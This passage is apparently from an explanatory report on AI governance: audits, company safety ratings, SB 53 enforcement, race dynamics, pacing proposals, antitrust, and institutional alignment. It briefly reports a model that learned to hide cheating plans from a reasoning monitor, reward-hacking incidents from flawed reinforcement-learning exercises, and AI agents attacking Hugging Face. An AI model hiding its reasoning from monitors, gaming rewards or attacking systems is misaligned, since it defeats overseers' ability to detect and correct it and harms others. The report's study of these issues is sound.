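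### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for next year's fee has a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested how much this matters in a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors systematically reported readings just under the legal limit, although the true readings were typically higher.

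The researchers randomly chose a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution. This is much better evidence than any we have on AI audits, because the study compared two ways of auditing similar factories and measured pollution as well as the accuracy of the audit reports.

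AI audits will be harder than pollution audits, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would deceive its operators, as there is to measure what comes out of a chimney. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to work on this problem. AVERI develops standards for audits but does not carry them out. Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance. The lowest is a short audit that relies heavily on what the company provides, and the highest involves continuous checks designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

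An Illinois audit could find that a company had followed every step of a weak framework. Readers of the audit would also need a way to tell weak frameworks from strong ones, which is one thing public ratings are meant to provide.

### How the ratings work

The best-known rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, used public documents and a company survey to collect evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It organised the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts graded each company in each area against absolute standards and gave written reasons, and the institute averaged their grades.

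| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

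The last column covers plans for keeping control of AI that could threaten humanity's survival. Mistral came last overall even though it had signed the European code, so signing the code doesn't reliably predict how these reviewers rate a company.

The reviewers could decide how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Some reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, and a more sympathetic panel might have awarded higher grades, so the ranking and the written reasons are more informative than the difference between a C and a C+. The reasons include specific faults that a company could fix. For example, the institute recommends that OpenAI end its leadership's power to override its internal safety advisory group.

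SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates AI companies on risk management, including how well they identify, analyse and treat risks and assign responsibility for them. In its July 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored 35 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18.

METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, compares AI companies' safety policies without grading them. The December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies and compares, for example, which capabilities trigger extra safeguards and when each company would halt development. Readers can use it to see what a company's policy leaves out.

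The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, checks whether companies keep their promises. It tracked whether developers met the commitment they made at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and it monitors their websites for unannounced policy changes. In 2025 it pointed out that xAI had missed its own deadline for a final framework, which the company published about three months late.

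### Scoring the White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 companies to accept eight voluntary commitments, including testing models for dangerous capabilities and watermarking AI-generated images. Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that each company had met each one by the end of 2024.

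Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. A company got a point only if its own published documents showed that it had done what it promised.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67 per cent, and Apple came last with 13.

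Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would have to copy to steal it. They averaged 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had shared non-public information with the government. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps companies market them.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Some high scores are also misleading. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many because none of their models produce images or sound. Others got credit for vague promises that are hard to break, such as "protecting children".

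The scores also can't show that the commitments changed anything. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 per cent and the next eight 45 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers were already acting in line with the commitments. Measuring the commitments' effect would require data on what each company was doing before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as fulfilling them and require companies to report what they did. The December 2026 promises include an outside auditor, which the 2023 ones lacked.

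### Whether any of this has changed what companies do

Laws have changed what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI produced fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Several of them had frameworks before any law required one, so the laws are only part of the explanation.

The institute found that over the same period, the first four of those companies weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as the erosion of a voluntary system before governments have built a lasting replacement. The companies were writing longer documents with fewer firm promises. A law that punishes companies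 for breaking promises may encourage them to withdraw those promises instead.

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI said those safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that this one could not. As Fortune (2026) reported, the Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't prove that, because an earlier and weaker model already led the world on tests of autonomous work. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rule before the release.

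Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing state law. The allegation is not a finding that OpenAI broke the law, and such a finding would be hard to make because OpenAI wrote the rule and ran the tests used to decide whether it applied.

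The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a larger gap. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose the attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The law counts an event as a critical incident if someone dies or is injured in certain ways, if a catastrophic risk comes about, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A successful attack on another company may not meet any of these criteria, partly because the law sets a high threshold for a catastrophe.

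OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, told Mission Local that SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, could have started work on compulsory audits and on preventing such incidents. That is plausible but hard to check, because an annual audit might have happened months before the test that went wrong.

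There is even less evidence that ratings make AI companies safer. xAI published its framework after the Midas Project criticised it, but it had already promised to do so, and the European rules were taking effect that month. Even in simpler industries, the effect of ratings is disputed. Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, and Jin and Leslie (2003) credited the grades with a 20 per cent fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the data and attributed the apparent fall to an earlier salmonella outbreak unrelated to the grades.

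Ratings may work better through campaigners than through customers. Kogen (2024), cited by Wang and colleagues, studied an index that scores technology companies on human rights. After interviewing people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, Kogen concluded that the index gave social movements clear, newsworthy and usable information. The AI Safety Index could help legislators and journalists in the same way, even if customers don't use its grades to choose a chatbot.

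### Compliance on paper

A company can satisfy a disclosure law by publishing a document that changes nothing in its laboratories. If it promises only "appropriate" safeguards, it is almost impossible for it to break that promise. The Future of Life Institute criticises the new frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

AI developers have run into the same problem with their models. In 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on a task. Under strong pressure of this kind, the model learned to cheat without writing down the plan. The penalty applied to a visible sign of cheating, and a law that covers only companies' published frameworks risks the same mistake.

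Supporters of these laws can reply that a weak framework is still more useful than none. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of a specific breach only because OpenAI had published a specific rule, and SB 53 made that breach a possible offence as well as an embarrassment. Published frameworks also let employees and auditors compare what they see with what the company said it would do. But this is true only if the rules are precise enough to break. Minimum standards, such as those in the SAFE AI Act, would stop companies from choosing easy rules, if the government knew enough to set good ones.

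### Capture

Regulators can also end up serving the companies they regulate. In August 2026 OpenAI called for California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might help prevent a catastrophe but might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering its competitors.

If compliance costs every covered company $5 million a year, that is 1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.01 per cent for one that earns $50 billion. The larger company might happily pay that to slow down a smaller rival.

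The state laws reduce this danger by exempting companies with lower revenue from most requirements. This protects new competitors, but it also exempts small companies with dangerous models. A rule can be good even if it serves a company's interests. Compulsory audits, for example, would put OpenAI's own conduct under closer inspection, regardless of how they affected its rivals.

Dependence on the industry's expertise is harder to avoid. Few people outside the developers know how to examine a frontier model, and many of those who do have worked for a developer or would like to. Independent funding helps, as it did in Gujarat, but a regulator also needs its own technical staff. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta's office plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". It will be competing for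 them with the companies it investigates while paying state salaries.

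## Agreements among rival AI developers

A developer that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to a rival that doesn't. Rivals could avoid this by agreeing to slow down together, though each would have a reason to break the agreement. A regulator could slow every developer in its country at once, but the United States has no binding federal rules on frontier AI.

### Why companies that prefer caution may still race

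Suppose two companies, A and B, are competing for profits worth 10, and each can either be careful or race. If they behave alike, they split the profits evenly. If only one races, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. Each company that races adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would cost each company 10. The table gives their expected payoffs, with A's listed first.

| | B is careful | B races |
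|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 5, 5 | −1, 7 |
| A races | 7, −1 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 7 by racing and only 5 by being careful. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and loses 1 by being careful. Racing gives A a better result whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, though each would get 5 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A promise to be careful doesn't change these payoffs, but monitoring can lower the expected payoff from cheating. Suppose A promises to be careful and then races, and B has a probability q of finding out in time to race too. A's expected payoff from cheating is then q + 7(1 − q) = 7 − 6q, which is less than the 5 it gets from keeping its word if q is more than one third. Monitoring could therefore miss most violations and still deter both companies from cheating, as long as it caught the rest early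 enough for the other company to respond.

Repetition can have the same effect. Suppose the companies face this choice with every generation of models, and a single breach makes both race from then on. If d is the chance of another round, keeping the agreement is worth 5/(1 − d), while breaking it is worth 7 + d/(1 − d). Keeping it is at least as good as breaking it if d is at least one third. But a company that expects its next model to win the market for good has no later rounds to worry about. An agreement between AI developers would therefore be weakest just before the most important models.

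The companies may also disagree about the danger. If each would lose more than 20 in a catastrophe, being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the dilemma disappears. But if one company puts the loss at 30 and the other puts it at 10, the more worried company holds back, and the less worried one wins the market and ends up with the technology.

### The race to the precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) models a race among n teams to build AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

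A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than risk-taking in deciding who wins.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, every team chooses the safety level s = μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1. More teams mean less safety because a team suffers from its own recklessness only if it wins. With many rivals, it probably won't win, so it has little to lose by cutting precautions.

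If everyone's capability is public, the outcome depends on Δ, the leader's advantage over the runner-up. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1. If it were any safer, the runner-up could overtake it by taking more risk, and would want to. When each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1). With μ = 2 and e = 1, these formulas give the following average chances of disaster:

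| Teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Information raises the danger because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows that a small cut in safety will put it ahead. A team without this information can't tell whether a cut would change anything. When enmity between teams is lower, knowing only one's own capability can be more dangerous than knowing everyone's, but knowing no team's capability is always safest.

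The teams in this model race once and can't make agreements. Information about capability harms them, whereas an agreement depends on information about conduct. Inspecting each other's safeguards makes it harder for developers to cheat, but they may race harder if they publish how close they are to each other. The proposals of late 2026 involve both kinds of disclosure.

### Anthropic's delay

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly building its own successors and a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage.

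Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so that the evaluators could verify its promises. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

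According to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei the same day, though Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had opposed slowing two days earlier. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals at the time and asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all. A pact that slowed every developer equally would tend to keep the leader ahead.

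*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlined a law based on risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI improving AI, and control over the pace of development. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and said no incident had prompted the delay.

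*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the precipice model, this delay corresponds to a leader using part of its lead, Δ, for safety. If the nearest rival were three months behind, six weeks would use up about half the lead.

Anthropic delayed one training run but didn't stop the research that makes later models better. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

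Amodei also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build better ones. The group's model predicts that repeating this wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are all medians, and the ranges around them are wide.

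Anthropic wanted to do more than postpone capabilities. Six weeks of security work could prevent theft of the model, which would be valuable even if the model arrived only three days late. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, added that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which is a bigger sacrifice than a late start.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

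On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman didn't say where to set the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. If no one checks compliance, q in the two-company game is close to zero.

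They did suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely pieces of text. A week earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and published OpenAI's scores as pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models.

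Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. A competitor could make the same calculation. Pachocki, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), acknowledged that publishing the scores gave rivals a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. On Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's account, that openness carries a risk unless an agreement follows.

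Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but argues that using it as a limit has three drawbacks.

Loss does not measure what a model learns after pretraining, especially from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for solving problems. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a combined measure of capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

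Kaplan also objects that developers could easily game the measure by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it would assign that text zero probability. Auditors would spot that trick, but they would probably miss some subtler ones.

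The last drawback is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely than pretraining to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to recent incidents. Companies would be shifting effort from a task outsiders can measure to one they can't, which is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

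Pachocki had admitted that perplexity leaves out progress after pretraining, and he never proposed it as the only measure. Larsen and colleagues share most of Kaplan's concerns but still think a perplexity limit would help if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because companies could improve a flawed standard after adopting it.

### The antitrust obstacle

A company may slow its own work, but agreeing with competitors to slow down together may violate the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A price-fixing cartel has the same kind of payoff table as the two AI companies, since each member gains when all hold back and gains even more by undercutting the others. Antitrust law deliberately keeps cartels fragile because their customers benefit when they collapse, whereas the public may benefit when a safety agreement holds.

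On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that this would give subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

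The plaintiffs' complaint relies on the executives' public statements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) recounts that Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and that Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies reached an agreement, and several executives welcoming the same essay may not amount to one.

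Amodei had asked the government at least to permit talks between companies, even if it took no part in them. Officials have been hostile. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration thinks the broad antitrust exemption the companies requested would protect them from competition. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted that companies asking for both more safety regulation and freedom from antitrust law were sincere. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse, although it too proposes a way to hold safety talks.

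The companies may not need an antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether safety cooperation between competitors fits within existing antitrust law or needs clearer guidance from regulators. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. The Justice Department, for example, will tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Even if it doesn't, customers can still sue, and an agreement to slow progress is much harder to defend than a shared testing method.

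### Agreements between countries

A pact among American companies would not bind Chinese ones, which Amodei estimates are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Paris Call may help its members learn about accidents, but it gives them no way to detect when a rival is racing.

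Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). The Paris Call lacks independent oversight, but the UN can't impose it on the United States or China. Those two countries have made one small start, with White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei's second essay welcomes.

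### Who works on verification and cooperation

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield list five conditions that help rivals cooperate. Four correspond to numbers in the payoff table: a large gain from mutual caution (the 5), a small loss for a careful company whose rival races (the −1), a small gain from cheating (the 7), and a bad outcome when everyone races (the 1). The fifth is trust that the other side will be careful.

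Other researchers study how to detect cheating. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to verify limits on large training runs. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep records that let inspectors check whether the snapshots came from the training run it had declared. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build a large secret data centre.

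In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent methods for detecting violations, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. If each method had a 10 per cent chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 per cent, which is above the one-third threshold in the two-company game. But engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of these technologies.

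The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, and the AI Futures Project has published a plan for a negotiated slowdown. METR and other evaluators offer a method that companies can use without a treaty. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, which Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, lets its members share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but it doesn't regulate how fast they develop AI.

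Larsen and colleagues warn that companies under a perplexity limit would keep discovering better training methods and store them up, so capabilities could jump if the limit ended or a company broke it. They would therefore restrict research into training methods as well. Inspectors would find this much harder to verify than the number of chips, since a training method can fit in an email, while chips are large, expensive and fairly easy to count.

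### The case against slowing down

Some critics doubt that developers are trapped in a race. Katja Grace argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people are too quick to assume an arms race, because a race that might kill the winner is not worth winning. In the payoff table, this applies when the loss from a catastrophe is greater than 20. Her argument is strongest for companies that already believe in the danger.

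Amodei thinks competition can also improve conduct, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but objects that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same. Recruitment can spread practices that researchers value and companies can adopt without great sacrifice, but it probably can't get a company to give up its lead.

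Delaying advanced AI can also cause deaths by delaying cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. Even if advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. This calculation leaves out future generations, who would strengthen the case for delay. It also leaves out the possibility that a delay achieves nothing because someone else builds the same system.

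Amodei rejects a pause mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, which he thinks must not happen. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* adds that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. A successful pact among a few companies could weaken that protection.

Lifland agrees that the United States shouldn't simply let China win, but doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. If they need many years, an American lead of 6 to 12 months is too short. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind.

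## Redesigning institutions alongside AI systems

Even developers that keep every safety agreement have to earn money, so they build what customers, advertisers and investors will pay for. Justin Rosenstein, who helped create Facebook's "like" button as a young engineer, recalls in *The Like Button Helped Social Media Put Profit Over People* (2026) that he hoped likes would help friends connect. But addiction was more profitable than connection, so the button became a way to keep people refreshing their feeds. In August 2026, Facebook's owner, Meta, agreed to a $17 billion settlement in a trial over social media addiction and promised to stop showing minors how many likes they get.

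Rosenstein expects that even if AI does exactly what people ask, they will ask for whatever the economy rewards. Some researchers conclude that AI systems and the institutions around them have to be aligned at the same time.

### Full-stack alignment

Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, call for jointly aligning AI systems and institutions with what people value. Their "stack" runs from individual users through AI systems and companies up to markets and governments. An AI system can serve its operator faithfully, which Korinek and Balwit call direct alignment, while the layers above it push the operator towards harm.

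The main example starts with a user who wants meaningful connection. A recommendation system can't observe connection, so it measures engagement, such as clicks. The company running it counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each layer uses a proxy for what the layer below measures.

Small errors add up along such a chain. Suppose each measure has a correlation of 0.8 with the one below it and carries no other information about the layers further down. Revenue would then correlate with connection at only 0.8³, or about 0.51, and would explain about a quarter of the variation in connection. By Goodhart's law, the correlation would weaken further once the company tried to raise revenue.

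Edelman and colleagues see two more reasons why institutions lose track of values. Shared goals can be hard to express, so a debate about schools becomes one about test scores. Elections and regulation also take years to correct a mistake, while technology changes much faster.

They also blame the way designers record what people value. Economists and AI developers often use preferences, which show that someone chose one thing over another but not why. A person who puts work before family looks the same in the data whether the cause is ambition or pressure from others. Economists can exclude choices distorted by addiction, but the preferences don't show which choices those are.

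Other developers write values in plain language. An AI system told to "be helpful" might give a student the answers to a take-home exam, explain only the ideas, or refuse. If developers add "be safe" after an accident, the system might refuse all medical questions. People asked about their values may also answer with slogans such as "Family Values", which can signal loyalty to a political side or stand for a detailed position on child welfare.

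The case against plain text seems weaker to me than the case against preferences. Laws are text too, and courts make them workable with precedents and rules of interpretation. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that law has this extra structure, but a developer could also write reasons and precedents into an AI's instructions. Experiments are needed to find out whether a more formal system would make AI behave more consistently.

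### Thick models of value

Their alternative is "thick models of value", structured ways of representing values and norms that limit what counts as a value without prescribing which values people should hold. They compare this to grammar, which constrains how sentences are formed but leaves speakers free to say what they want. A good model would distinguish lasting values from addictions and fads, represent goals that people share, and apply old values sensibly to new situations.

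A model can do this in several ways. It might accept only things that are part of living well, which would exclude getting rich as a means to something else. It might count a rule as a norm only if a community follows it in practice. It might favour values that hold up from many points of view, as honesty does. Or it might check whether a new value improves on an old one. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might settle on respect for the listener, which explains when each should come first.

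The most developed example is moral graph elicitation, by Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman. A chatbot interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The chatbot asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply. Some people who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" came to focus on whether the girl could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience.

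Participants then judge whether a person who moved from one value to another in that situation would become wiser. Each judgement adds an arrow to a graph, and an algorithm uses the arrows to find the values the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

The agreement is impressive for such a divisive question, but it measures satisfaction with the process, not how a model trained on the graph would behave. The method is also less neutral than the comparison with grammar suggests. It treats "follow Biblical teachings" as an ideological statement and looks for the value behind it, but a devout participant might reply that obedience to scripture *is* the value. Edelman and colleagues themselves ask how anyone could tell whether an AI that helps people reflect on their values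 is subtly manipulating them.

They propose five uses for thick models:

| Use | Example of the problem | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Personal assistants | An assistant built to be engaging makes vulnerable people dependent on it | Find out what users care about, such as enjoying exercise instead of merely living longer |
| Agents that follow norms | An AI moderator bans members of a minority for reclaiming a slur | Learn a community's real norms and reason about which rules its members could accept |
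| Negotiation | AI agents turn a small trade dispute into threats of sanctions and cyberattacks | Have agents commit to stated values and seek terms that each side can justify to the other |
| The economy | AI companions displace human relationships | Pay companies for improving customers' lives |
| Democratic regulation | A company's AI obtains permits for a project that displaces people before they can object | Let AI representatives negotiate limits, guided by a record of the public's values |

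The second use builds on the normative competence that Hadfield's group studies. In the fourth use, an intermediary would represent thousands of customers and pay an AI company according to how much they benefited by their own standards. The company would then lose money if it made customers dependent on it.

Under this plan, the intermediary would still face the measurement problem. If it paid the company according to a wellbeing survey, the company would have a reason to make customers cheerful on the day of the survey. Edelman and colleagues list this kind of manipulation as an open question, and describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations.

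### Why institutions serve people now

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives a reason to redesign institutions soon. People influence institutions openly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may do more than elections to keep states responsive.

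For example, suppose a government spends 100 on training a worker, whose lifetime earnings then rise by 500. With a tax rate of 30 per cent, the government gets back 150, a profit of 50, so even a selfish ruler would pay for the training. If competition from AI cuts the rise in earnings to 100, the government gets back only 30 and loses 70. It would then train people only if it cared about them or feared losing their votes.

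Oil-rich "rentier states" offer a partial precedent. Governments funded by oil depend less on taxpayers and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. By contrast, Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for educated citizens helped move South Korea and Taiwan from autocracy to democracy. These comparisons don't prove that the source of a state's income determines how it treats people. Norway has vast oil wealth and a healthy democracy, though it was already a democracy when it found the oil.

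In their scenario, people can lose their say over the future even if no AI system rebels. Companies that hand decisions to AI outcompete those that don't, and workers lose income and bargaining power. The winning companies use their wealth to shape public opinion and the law, which makes it harder for governments to protect the workers. People might still grow richer as they lose influence. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until people struggled to meet basic needs.

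*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind and notes that they all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption is open to doubt, because millions of people losing their livelihoods would still have votes at first and might use them to stop the process. Kulveit and colleagues reply that each system weakens the others' ability to resist, but they admit that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome. If they are right, the time to secure better institutions is while governments and companies still need people.

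### Reverse alignment

In their 2026 essay *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, Weyl, Evans and White start from institutions instead of a theory of value. They use "reverse alignment" to mean creating and redesigning institutions, norms and skills so that societies can use AI safely and share its benefits. This differs from the "reverse alignment problem", in which people become more machine-like to suit machines.

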